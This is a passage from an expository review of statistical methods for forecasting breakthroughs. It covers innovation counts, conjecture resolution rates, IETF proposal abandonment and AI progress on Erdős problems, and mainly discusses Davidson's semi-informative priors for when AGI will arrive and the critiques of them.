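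Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, then merged two existing lists into one series. It runs from 1764 to 1976, with between zero and eight innovations a year, each entered once at its earliest recorded date. Even after they allowed for a curved trend, the counts varied more than a Poisson process would produce. But they found no regular cycle, and no sign that one burst of innovation made another more likely soon afterwards. They conclude that the long-wave authors had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

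De Groot and Franses (2005) disagree in *Cycles in basic innovations*. They fitted a Poisson model with cycles to the same series and report five cycles, of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. They tried every length from 1 to 66 years and kept the ones that fitted best, but they didn't adjust their significance tests for that search. Even without that adjustment, the 13-year and 34-year cycles aren't statistically significant, with p-values of 0.11 and 0.34. A Poisson model also makes p-values too small when the real counts vary more than the model allows.

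The 61-year cycle has the lowest p-value, 0.0001, but the series covers only three and a half such cycles. Part of the apparent cycle may be the curved trend that Silverberg and Verspagen found, since de Groot and Franses allow only for steady exponential growth. The cycle would also have been little use for prediction, because the low points of the economy's long wave coincided with low points in innovation before about 1850 but with peaks in innovation after 1883.

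All of these studies depend on judgements about what counts as a major innovation and when it happened. De Groot and Franses acknowledge that the choice is partly arbitrary and that the series gives every innovation the same weight, regardless of its effect on the economy. The rising trend may therefore come partly from compilers remembering recent innovations better.

### Two kinds of uncertainty about the rate

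In a Poisson process with a known rate, the variance of the yearly count equals its mean. Statisticians call counts with a larger variance overdispersed. Lawless (1987) describes negative binomial models as perhaps the most convenient way to handle overdispersed counts. Silverberg and Verspagen found that a negative binomial model fitted their series significantly better than a pure Poisson model.

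The negative binomial distribution arises when the Poisson rate itself varies. Suppose that each year's rate λ is a random draw from a gamma distribution with mean μ and shape k, so that its variance is μ²/k. Given λ, the count has mean λ and variance λ. The overall variance is the average of the variance within a year plus the variance of the rate between years:

Var(count) = E[λ] + Var(λ) = μ + μ²/k.

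The chance of a year with no innovations is (k/(k + μ))^k. This is the Lomax survival function after one year, with β = k/μ. The formulas match because both models average a Poisson process over a gamma distribution of rates. In the Lomax model, the gamma distribution represents uncertainty about a single constant rate, whereas here it represents real changes in the rate from year to year.

The two are indistinguishable over a single year but differ greatly over a decade. The table shows three cases, each with an average of two innovations a year. The gamma distribution has shape 2.

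| | Known, fixed rate | New rate drawn every year | One unknown rate for all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a year with none | 13.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Variance of a one-year count | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Variance of a ten-year total | 20 | 40 | 220 |
| Forecast for next year, after only five innovations in ten years | 2 | 2 | 0.64 |

A decade with few breakthroughs is strong evidence of a low rate if the rate is fixed but unknown, but if the rate changes independently every year, such a decade is bad luck and the forecast stays at two.

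If breakthroughs had arrived at a fixed rate, the yearly counts in the one historical record available would vary no more than a Poisson process allows, even if nobody knew the rate. Silverberg and Verspagen found more variation than that (overdispersion), which is evidence that the rate changed over time. It doesn't show how uncertain anyone should be about a single project.

The two kinds of uncertainty also lead to different forecasts for a single breakthrough. Suppose the hazard follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and a mean of 1% a year. If it is redrawn every year, good and bad years average out, and after 50 years of failure the chance of success in the next 16 is 14.8%, the same as with a constant hazard of 1%. If it is instead drawn once and stays fixed at an unknown value, the chance is 11.7%.

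Overdispersion can also occur because one event makes the next more likely. The teaching notes *Negative binomial regression* call this contagion. For example, a new material might quickly lead to several new machines. Silverberg and Verspagen's tests are evidence against such effects lasting from year to year, but a list of major innovations could easily miss the smaller ones that follow them.

### How long conjectures stay open

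Records of individual problems bear more directly on the wait for one breakthrough. In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected mathematical conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved. It updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the results closely. That half-life implies a hazard of 0.59% a year, or about 1 in 170, and a 9% chance that an open conjecture will be resolved in the next 16 years.

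The list includes conjectures that are still open, so their total waits are not yet known. Bergal handles these with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method for such cases. For each age at which a conjecture was resolved, the estimator divides the number resolved at that age by the number that had stayed open until then, and the estimated survival function falls by that fraction. A conjecture that is still open after 60 years therefore counts among the open conjectures up to age 60 and then drops out of the calculation.

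For example, suppose mathematicians resolved three of five conjectures, at ages 20, 50 and 80, and the other two are still open at ages 30 and 120. At age 20, one of five is resolved, so the survival function falls to 80%. At age 50, only three are at risk, because the conjecture now aged 30 has not been observed that long. One of those three is resolved, which lowers the estimate to 53%. At age 80 it falls to 27%. The estimated median time to resolution is therefore 80 years, whereas the median for the three resolved conjectures alone is 50.

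The table compares Bergal's exponential with a Lomax distribution of shape 1 with the same median. This comparison helps show how strongly the close fit supports a constant hazard.

| Years since posed | Still open, exponential | Still open, Lomax | Resolved in next 16 years, exponential | Resolved in next 16 years, Lomax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74% | 70% | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 55% | 54% | 9.0% | 6.9% |
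| 200 | 31% | 37% | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| 400 | 9% | 23% | 9.0% | 3.0% |

Over the first century, the two survival functions are never more than about four percentage points apart. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would require about two hundred conjectures that were 200 years old, or about thirty that were 400 years old. Bergal warns that the later part of the curve has few data points. Each point on a survival curve also builds on the one before, so the points can lie close to a smooth line even when the evidence is thin.

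Bergal left the final point, at 750 years, out of the fit because the estimated share of conjectures still open there is zero, and the spreadsheet function could not take the logarithm of zero. She notes that the point seems to lie reasonably near the exponential curve, which predicts 1.2%. But the Kaplan-Meier estimate falls to zero whenever the longest wait in the data ends in success, even if only one conjecture waited that long, so the zero is weak evidence about how many very old problems remain open.

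A constant hazard would be surprising, because the average hazard of a mixed set of problems falls as mathematicians solve the easy ones. If half the conjectures had a hazard of 2% a year and half 0.2%, the average would drop from 1.1% to 0.46% within a century. More effort could offset this decline, but to hold the average at 1.1%, total effort would have to be about 4.6 times as high at the end of the century as at the start. The number of mathematicians has grown a great deal, so the hazard per calendar year may be flat because rising effort has offset a falling hazard per unit of effort.

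Bergal lists further errors that come from the choice of conjectures. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody proved it, which makes old problems look easier than they were. They may also remember conjectures because they were hard, which makes typical problems look harder than they are. Recent solutions also get extra attention. These errors work in different directions, so the size of the combined error is unknown, and the 1-in-170 figure applies at best to conjectures famous enough for Wikipedia.

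### Goals that nobody reached

Forecasters also look beyond mathematics. Davidson compares AGI with, among other things, ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field has set out to build. He calls the choice of such comparisons highly subjective. Measuring how long these goals take is also hard, because a list of completed goals leaves out the unfinished ones.

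The resulting error can be large. Suppose researchers had taken up new goals at a steady pace over the past 200 years, and each goal had a hazard of 0.5% a year. They would have reached only 37% of the goals by now. The median wait among those successes would be 46 years, while the true median for all the goals would be 139 years.

The Kaplan-Meier method could account for unfinished goals if somebody had recorded them when work began, but it can't recover goals that people forgot. Historians write at length about fields that succeeded, while a field that spent thirty years on an approach and then closed its laboratories often doesn't appear on any list. Start dates are also uncertain. One could date work on flying machines from the first sketches or from the first serious experiments, which might be centuries apart.

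### What researchers believed when they gave up

An archive that includes failed projects avoids much of this problem. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary body that develops internet standards, keeps every version of every proposal, including abandoned ones. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) uses this archive to estimate how likely researchers thought they were to succeed and how fast they learned. The paper describes these as the first such estimates for research and development.

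Ganglmair and colleagues collected 16,091 proposals first submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) between 1996 and 2009. Their main estimates use the 14,444 that were candidates to become standards or ended in failure, and 85% of these were abandoned. The IETF publishes a proposal only when participants reach a rough consensus, so the researchers treat that consensus as the breakthrough.

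Their model uses a two-point prior, in which p is the probability that a proposal is good, meaning that it can win a consensus. Each revision of a good proposal produces a consensus with probability b. After each version, the proposal's authors compare the expected benefit of another revision with its cost, which varies at random. Even after winning a consensus, they may revise the text before publication, because standards that went through more revisions tend to receive more citations in patents, which Ganglmair and colleagues use to measure a standard's value.

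A proposal has an estimated 59% chance of being good (95% confidence interval 51% to 73%), and a good proposal has an estimated 17% chance of reaching consensus at each revision (16% to 20%). By Bayes' rule, a team's belief that its proposal is good falls from 59% to 41% after four revisions without a consensus, and to 24% after eight. An estimated 31% of good proposals end in publication. Teams abandon the rest because they have become too pessimistic or have better uses for their time.

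Almost 40% of proposals in the archive never get a revision, but fewer than 10% of those that reach a fifth version stop there. The hazard rate of publication rises from zero at the first version to about 10% at the eighth, even though every team without a consensus is growing less hopeful. It rises because teams that have won a consensus keep revising for a while before they publish, and because many of the teams without one have left. An observer who had only the publication dates could easily conclude that researchers don't learn from failure.

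Estimating beliefs from decisions to quit requires strong assumptions, because a team may quit when it loses hope or when it finds something better to do. Ganglmair and colleagues prove that, in their two-period example, any value of b above a certain minimum can fit the data perfectly if one can choose p and the costs freely. They therefore assume that a revision costs the same before and after a consensus. When they let the two costs differ by a fixed amount, p falls to 42% and b rises to 26%.

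In another version, they estimate the costs from 1,647 less controversial documents, such as guidelines, assuming that these always win a consensus. This gives a p of 45% and a b of 30%. With those values, a team would be only 4.5% confident after eight unsuccessful revisions, compared with 24% under the main estimates. Across all the versions in their main comparison, p ranges from 32% to 75% and b from 10% to 35%. Both estimates are higher for proposals from official working groups than for the full sample, perhaps because those proposals get more feedback.

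Ganglmair and colleagues also assume that teams' beliefs are right on average, so p is both the share of good proposals and teams' initial confidence. The archive doesn't record what teams believed. When the researchers simulate teams with wrong beliefs, they find that overconfidence does more harm than pessimism, because overconfident teams make many revisions to bad ideas, while pessimistic teams lose only a few good ones.

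The model reproduces the main features of the observed hazards, which supports the view that researchers learn from failure and stop. This fit is weaker evidence for the two-point prior, because Ganglmair and colleagues don't compare it with a continuous prior such as the gamma. The projects are also small, with revisions about three months apart and fewer than four versions of the average proposal, so the estimates of p and b can't be applied to a problem that has been open for decades.

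### Open problems after AI systems joined in

Nearly all of these records come from work by people alone. In 2026 AI systems began to solve research problems in mathematics, so researchers can check whether a hazard rate estimated from human work still applies when AI does some of the work.

Much of the evidence concerns questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and records which are open. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the site during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. That is about 67 a year, or a tenth of the number open in August 2026. But mathematicians had solved some of these problems years earlier, and no one had reported the solutions to the site, so the true rate of discovery was lower.

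AI systems at first helped mainly by finding forgotten solutions, which Scientific American describes as an improved form of literature search. In at least two cases, however, a language model produced an original proof with little human input. A forecaster who dates breakthroughs by when a website changes a problem's status will count both, although only the original proofs are discoveries.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark from Epoch AI that makes the comparison cleaner. It has 68 problems, which Bloom picked from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This removes most doubt about whether a proof is valid, though somebody still has to confirm that the Lean version states the original problem correctly.

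Epoch AI (2026) gives each system one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. In the first evaluation, which covered five systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 problems (3%). With so few successes, its chance of solving such a problem in one attempt could plausibly be from 0.4% to 10%.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. This total includes every solution, with or without AI, so it doesn't measure what AI systems can do alone. All 68 problems were open in August, so a quarter of them were solved in at most three months. At the rate for famous conjectures, 0.59% a year, the expected number of solutions in three months would be 0.1. At the rate at which problems on Bloom's website changed status in 2024 and 2025, it would be fewer than two.

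Part of the difference comes from the choice of problems. Many Erdős problems had received little effort before, and a new benchmark draws attention to its problems. Neither fact seems enough to explain a tenfold increase over the website's earlier rate, especially since Bloom chose harder problems than average and the earlier figure includes old solutions. The most likely explanation is that AI systems, alone or alongside mathematicians, greatly increased the amount of effective work on these problems.

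Other cases suggest that the change isn't limited to neglected questions. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that an AI system solved a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had failed to prove it then and in several later attempts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant contributions of their own to research mathematics, citing the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Estimating a hazard rate from these individual successes would also require a count of the problems that AI systems failed to solve.

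The new rate may be no more stable than the old one. If the hazard on the 68 problems stayed constant, half of the remaining 51 would be solved within about seven months. The hazard could fall, because the solved problems were probably the easiest, or rise, because developers keep releasing better systems.

Counting attempts or dollars instead of years would account for some of the change in effort, but repeated attempts at the same problem may not be independent. A model that fails once may lack an idea the proof needs, and would then fail in much the same way the next time. If GPT-6 Astra had an independent 3% chance on every attempt, a hundred attempts at one problem would give a 95% chance of success and cost at most $30,000. If instead 3% of the problems are within its reach and the others aren't, a hundred attempts at each problem will solve no more of them than a single attempt at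 each.

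## Priors for AGI based on the absence of success so far

Several forecasters have built a prior for when AGI will arrive using little more than the rough date researchers began trying to build it and the fact that decades of work have not succeeded.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that every day has the same unknown probability p of a sunrise, and that p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. His answer, the rule of succession, is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the N real ones, one with a sunrise and one without.

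For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and the rule gives the chance that the next one fails. The field conventionally dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of another failure is then 65/66, followed by 66/67, and so on. Over the 16 years to the end of 2036, the product is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or 80%,

so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%.

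Applied in 1956, the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI within the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson objects that highly ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast, and that these high starting probabilities still inflate the forecast in 2020. Under Laplace's rule, the 64 failures are the only reason for doubt. Someone who also expected AGI to be hard before the work began should give a lower figure.

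The forecast for the first decade also depends on how long a trial lasts, because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success regardless of its length. The chance of AGI within those ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. For forecasts made in 2020, the length of a trial hardly matters. Monthly trials give a 20.0% chance of AGI by 2036, and yearly trials give 19.8%.

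### Forecasts from elapsed time alone

In 2022 Sevilla and Erdil proposed a time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, which removes this dependence on the length of a trial. For an event that has never happened, one can get the same effect by making the trials shorter and shorter. With k trials a year and T years of failure, Laplace's chance of no success in the next t years is (kT + 1)/(kT + kt + 1). As k grows, this approaches

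T/(T + t).

For AGI at the end of 2020, the chance of no success by 2036 is 64/80, which again gives a 20% chance of AGI by then. The formula is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, which also describes the wait for a new record in a search among ideas.

Fallenstein and Mennen proposed a Pareto distribution for the arrival of AGI in 2013, and Davidson notes that Laplace's rule was one of their arguments for it. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt reached the same family of distributions through a different argument. If we don't know even the scale of a problem's difficulty, our prior shouldn't favour any scale, and only a power law has that property. Ruling out the amounts of effort that have already failed leaves a Pareto distribution. The argument doesn't fix the exponent, and a lower exponent means a longer wait. With an exponent of one half, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 11% instead of 20%. Cotton-Barratt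 hoped to estimate the exponent from a broad set of solved problems, though leaving out unsolved problems would make research look too quick.

If the wait for a breakthrough follows a Pareto distribution, it shows the Lindy effect, meaning that the longer it has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. With an exponent of 1, the median further wait always equals the time already spent, so 64 years of failure imply a median of 64 more. Toby Ord shows that the effect doesn't require a falling hazard. A constant hazard produces it if nobody knows the hazard's value, as in the learning models, and even a rising hazard can produce it.

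A forecaster who believes that AI research gets more productive every year can still become less hopeful about the next year as years pass without success. Suppose the hazard at time t is a·t, where the slope a has an exponential prior with mean 1/β. The survival function is then β/(β + t²/2), and the forecaster's hazard, given no success so far, is t/(β + t²/2). This rises until t reaches √(2β) and then falls, even though the true hazard keeps rising. In the long run, the median further wait is about 41% of the time already spent.

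Davidson accepts this kind of reasoning for very old problems but not for young ones. Someone who knows only that a building has stood for a month shouldn't expect it to come down in about another month, because most buildings last much longer than that. A Pareto prior with exponent 1 has the same problem. If the first year of research fails, it gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the second, just as it gives a 50% chance in the second thirty years if the first thirty fail. The time-invariant rule removes the sensitivity to trial length but is still too optimistic about the start of research.

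It also doesn't settle which input to count. In Davidson's test of Laplace's rule, counting each researcher-year as a trial raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 71%, because the number of AI researchers was growing so fast that most of the researcher-years up to 2036 were still to come.

### A rule with four inputs

Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and asks what they should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive. Each year, the person learned only how much time, labour and computation had gone into AI research, and that AGI still didn't exist. They knew what usually comes of ambitious research projects, but not what AI systems could do. Davidson calls the resulting belief a "semi-informative" prior.

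His rule assumes, like Laplace's, that each trial has the same unknown chance p of success, but it leaves four inputs open. The start date determines which failures count. The trial definition sets the unit of effort, such as a calendar year. The chance that the first trial succeeds is 1/N. The number of virtual successes, v, determines how slowly failures lower the estimate of p. Laplace's rule for AGI is the special case where trials are yearly and start in 1956, N = 2 and v = 1.

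The update follows from treating the prior as a set of imaginary observations. If v of them are successes and the overall success rate is 1/N, there must be vN observations in total. After n real failures there are still v successes, but now out of vN + n observations, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is

E(p) = v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v).

The number of trials needed therefore follows a beta-geometric distribution. In the continuous version, v is the shape parameter k of the Lomax distribution and vN is its β.

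For calendar years, Davidson prefers N = 300 and v = 1. The chance of AGI in the first year is then 1/300, and after 64 failures it is 1/364. The chance of failure in each of the next 16 years is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, or 95.8%,

which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

With one virtual success, the median further wait is N − 1 + n trials. This was 299 years at the outset and 363 by the end of 2020. Each year without AGI makes the median arrival date two years later, one because a year has passed and one because the median further wait grows by a year.

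The table shows how the first-trial probability changes the forecast, with yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 50 years | Chance per year after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 51% | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 4.8% | 1/1064 | 1.5% |
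| 1/3000 | 1.6% | 1/3064 | 0.5% |

Sixty-four failures should greatly lower the forecast of someone who expected quick success, but barely change that of someone who expected a wait of centuries. In this model, the failures keep the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 20%, however optimistic the starting point, but they can't by themselves justify a figure near 1%. Davidson concludes that a very low forecast has to come from believing, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. People who say that AGI must be far off because researchers have already tried for so long are relying more on that earlier belief than on the record of failure.

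### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input, and the evidence for it is weak. Davidson compares AGI with four kinds of event.

| Comparison | Reasoning | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years, but the list favours fields that succeeded | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
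| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten such efforts should yield less than half a success in ten years | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | History has perhaps two examples | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 open ones a year | About 1/170 |

Davidson considers the first comparison the most informative, because AI is a serious field and AGI is one of its central aims. The second is a check against absurd results: a method is too generous if applying it to every ambitious project predicts implausibly many world-changing inventions. The third sets an upper limit based on the common doubt that AGI would change too much to be realistic. Conjectures have the best data, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

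He chooses a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central estimate of 1/300 without using a formula to combine these figures. He says that one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. (Epoch AI's guide gives 4% as his best guess for the first-trial probability, but 4% is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.) His reviewers suggested other comparisons, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and teleportation, hard business problems, and the time between the first idea for a technology and a working version.

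Hindsight makes it harder to choose the first-trial probability, which should describe what was reasonable in 1956. Everyone who chooses one today knows that the early decades brought no AGI. If that knowledge lowered their estimate, they count the same failures twice, once in N and again in n. In the extreme case, where 1/300 already allowed for all 64 failures, the right value for 1956 would be 1/236 and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 5.1% rather than 4.2%. Davidson granted in an online discussion of the work that his range may double-count failures in this way, which would make it too conservative.

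The number of virtual successes matters less. For someone who starts with a yearly chance of 1/100, fifty years of failure lower it to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, to 1/150 with one, and to 1/105 with ten. Davidson thinks the drop to 1/600 is much too large, because fifty failures aren't very surprising when the yearly chance is 1/100. He thinks the drop to 1/105 is too small, because it would make sense only for someone who already knew almost exactly how hard AGI was. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, going from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

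The start date has a large effect on the forecast only if the first-trial probability is high. Around 2000, a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may have. Starting then raises the forecast from 8.9% to 12% if the first-trial probability is 1/100, but only from 4.2% to 4.8% if it is 1/300.

People have tried to save themselves work since ancient times, so the count of failed trials could start as early as 5000 BC. If every year since then counts as a full trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 0.2%. But a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technological progress than a year in the twentieth century, so Davidson weights each year by an estimate of that progress, using the growth of French income per person. The seven millennia before 1956 then count as about 139 modern years. A first-trial probability of 1/100 in 5000 BC becomes 1/239 in 1956,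 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5%.

### Counting researchers and computation

To account for the growth of AI research, Davidson repeats the calculation with each trial defined as a 1% increase in total AI researcher-years. He supports this choice with the idea production function. To set the first-trial probability for the new definition, he assumes that using calendar years as trials would give the right answer for a field growing at a typical rate. His typical rate is 4.3% a year, which was the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014.

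AI research grew faster. His preferred indicator, the number of peer-reviewed papers on AI, rose by about 11% a year over two decades. At that rate, a calendar year of AI research contains as many 1% increases as 2.48 years in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 become 159 ordinary years of failure, and the next 16 become 40 ordinary years of opportunity. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

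40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

Faster growth thus raises the forecast, even though it also adds failures. The size of the increase depends on how fast fields typically grow. If they grow at 8.6% a year, the forecast is only 5.1%. Estimates of AI's own growth based on other indicators range from 3% to 21%.

Davidson counts computation in the same way, as 1% increases in the largest amount that anyone has used on one system. To compare these with increases in research, he uses a study by OpenAI. It found that better algorithms had reduced the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. If total researcher-years doubled about once in that time, one doubling of research did as much as about five doublings of computation.

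In a typical field total research doubles every 16 years or so, so he counts each doubling of computation as about 3.3 ordinary years. He starts in 1956 with one dollar's worth of computation. By 2020 the price had fallen by a factor of about 10^11, and OpenAI had spent an estimated $4.6 million on computation to train its language model GPT-3. Together these give 59 doublings, or 193 ordinary years of failure. For 2036 he assumes another hundredfold fall in price. If the largest training run costs $100 million by then, that adds 11 doublings and gives a 7% chance of AGI. If it costs $100 billion, that adds 21 doublings and gives a 12% chance.

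Davidson also tries benchmarks from biology. One assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses 10^24 operations, roughly what a human brain may perform in thirty years. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23, so AGI might easily have come already, and its absence is evidence against quick success. The other benchmark puts the 50% point at 10^41 operations, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution, and starts counting only at 10^21. Nearly all of that range is still untried, so past failures hardly lower the estimate. When he averages the low and high spending assumptions, the first benchmark gives 12% by 2036. The second gives 18%, even though it assumes that AGI needs vastly more computation, because it starts counting later.

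His central estimates are 4% for calendar years, 8% for researcher-years and 15% for computation. The computation estimate is the most speculative. He acknowledges that it also goes somewhat beyond what the person in isolation was supposed to know, because it uses the ImageNet result and estimates of the brain's computing power.

### Combining the models

Davidson gives each model a weight for 1956 and then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Because AGI had not arrived by 2020, models that assigned a higher probability to AGI by then lose weight relative to the others. In his central case, the three input measures start with 30% each, and the hypothesis that AGI is impossible starts with 10%. The figures below use his inputs of a 1/300 first-trial probability, 11% growth in research and a largest training run costing $1 billion by 2036. The computation row combines the exchange-rate method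 with the two biological benchmarks and puts half the weight on evolution.

| Model | Weight in 1956 | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight after 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Computation | 30% | 72% | 28% | 14% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

The weighted average is a little over 7%. Davidson's calculation gives 7.5%, which he reports as 8%. The computation-based model contributes more than half of the average, so a reader who distrusts that model and moves its weight to the calendar-year model would get about 5%.

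His low estimate of 1% combines a first-trial probability of 1/1000 with no weight on computation and a 20% prior chance that AGI is impossible. His high estimate of 18% combines a first-trial probability of 1/100 with mostly late start dates and a training run costing $100 billion. He considers both quite extreme because each assumes that several independent inputs all push the estimate in the same direction. His central estimate for 2100 is 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. Epoch AI reads the central curve as giving a 10% chance by about 2044 and a median after 2100.

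If a prior gives some weight to AGI being impossible, greater optimism in 1956 can produce a lower forecast in 2020. For example, a prior might put 80% weight on Laplace's rule and 20% on AGI being impossible. Laplace's rule gave only a 1.5% chance of reaching the end of 2020 without AGI, so the weight on impossibility rises to 94% and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 1%. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 instead of Laplace's 1/2, the weight on impossibility rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. Davidson treats such a large shift towards impossibility as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

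These forecasts all date from 2021. Davidson also calculated that if AGI is still absent at the end of 2025, the chance of it arriving by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. He offered the lower figure to readers who thought the AI systems of 2021 were too limited for AGI to arrive within five years. It is now a better estimate than 8% for anyone who thinks no system met his definition by the end of 2025. Most of the drop comes from having 11 years left instead of 16. In the calendar-year model, for example, the chance falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, while the chance per year barely changes.

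### What the reviewers objected to

Three academic reviews accompanied the work. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected that the draft they read drew a falsely precise final probability, 7.3%, from much vaguer inputs. Davidson says in the published version that only the first significant figure is meaningful. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the range of 1% to 18% also depends on weights that he set by intuition.

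The computer scientist Joseph Halpern didn't want to represent this kind of uncertainty with a single probability distribution. He contrasted a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. By symmetry, each has a 50% chance of landing heads, but we know far more about the first. A prior over p captures part of this difference. After ten heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives the unknown coin an 11/12 chance of another, while the fair coin stays at 1/2. For AGI, the number of virtual successes helps determine how strongly the estimate responds to evidence. But averaging over all the models gives a single figure of 8%, which doesn't show how much their estimates differed. A decision-maker who has to guard against bad outcomes might reasonably want the 4%, 8% and 15% separately.

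Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by describing an ideal mathematical paper, in which readers can find the assumptions and conclusions in the abstract and introduction and skip the rest if they trust the author not to make mistakes. In other papers, they have to dig for key assumptions. The central estimate rests on many assumptions. Besides the four inputs, it needs two growth rates, a price forecast, a spending forecast, an exchange rate between research and computation, and a set of weights. Davidson published a calculator that lets readers change these assumptions, which makes them easier to test but doesn't give them more support.

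It's also unrealistic to treat research as a series of independent trials with the same chance of success, since AGI could hardly have appeared in 1957. Davidson agrees and discusses the problem at length in his reply to Hájek and Strasser. He suggests moving the start date to a time when success was possible, or requiring several separate achievements. He also argues that the trials are dispensable, because the forecast comes from a distribution over the total effort AGI will need, and one can judge whether that distribution is sensible without believing in the trials.

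### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

One could object that a "first-trial probability" doesn't describe anything real, since nobody in 1956 ran an experiment that could either have produced AGI or failed. This is a fair objection to Laplace's rule, which assigns 50% to the first trial however the forecaster defines a trial. The objection is weaker if the forecaster starts with a probability of AGI over a longer period and calculates the first-trial probability from that.

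For instance, if the chance of AGI within the first century of research is 25%, then with yearly trials and one virtual success, N must satisfy 100/(N − 1 + 100) = 0.25, which gives N = 301. With monthly trials, 1,200/(N − 1 + 1,200) = 0.25 gives N = 3,601. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 16/380 with yearly trials and 192/4,560 with monthly trials, or 4.2% in both cases. The first trial serves only to specify the whole curve. Davidson chooses his inputs this way and uses very small trials so that their size doesn't affect the results.

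The real difficulty is deciding whether the chance in the first century was 25%, 5% or 50%. Redefining the trial doesn't help with that.

A related worry is that the same formula would also make hopeless projects look respectable, such as the search for the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that the inputs would be very different. That search began much earlier, few people work on it now, no serious field treats it as a central aim, and a sensible prior would give a much higher probability that the goal is impossible. This is a good defence of the formula, but it also means that judgements made outside the formula largely determine the results.

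Those judgements may be too coarse to distinguish between similar goals. Grandmaster-level chess, AGI and superintelligence differ greatly in difficulty, but all three have been aims of the same field. Davidson says his comparisons would change somewhat from one milestone to another, but perhaps not for a slightly harder or easier definition of AGI. Such a change in definition could easily shift the forecast by a few years.

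### Leaving out what AI systems can do

By design, the method excludes all evidence about progress in AI. With N = 300 and calendar-year trials, the chance of AGI in the year after 70 failures is 1/370, whether the best program can barely play draughts or AI systems can already do most office work.

Davidson accepts that some people consider the field's progress towards AGI the most important evidence, but he excludes it because estimates of that progress are controversial and because a prior provides a starting point to adjust using those estimates. He also says the prior isn't worth calculating when progress towards a goal is steady and measurable, as with the number of transistors on a chip, because extrapolating the trend works better. It also isn't worth calculating when clear warning signs would come first. For example, we can rule out a large city on Mars next year without Laplace's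 rule because there would already be signs of one, although the rule might help to predict when the first signs will appear.

In 2021 he thought the missing evidence would mostly lower the forecast for the next few years, since AI systems still fell far short of people at tasks such as running a company or doing scientific research. It could raise the forecast for the coming decades, because surveys of experts gave higher probabilities than his prior. How far to move from the prior depends on how reliable one thinks the measurements of progress are.

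The prior would be more convincing if the same method had worked on other technologies. Davidson proposes testing this by listing the inventions that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, applying the method to each, and checking whether the predicted share arrived on time. The list would have to come from documents of the period to avoid favouring successes.

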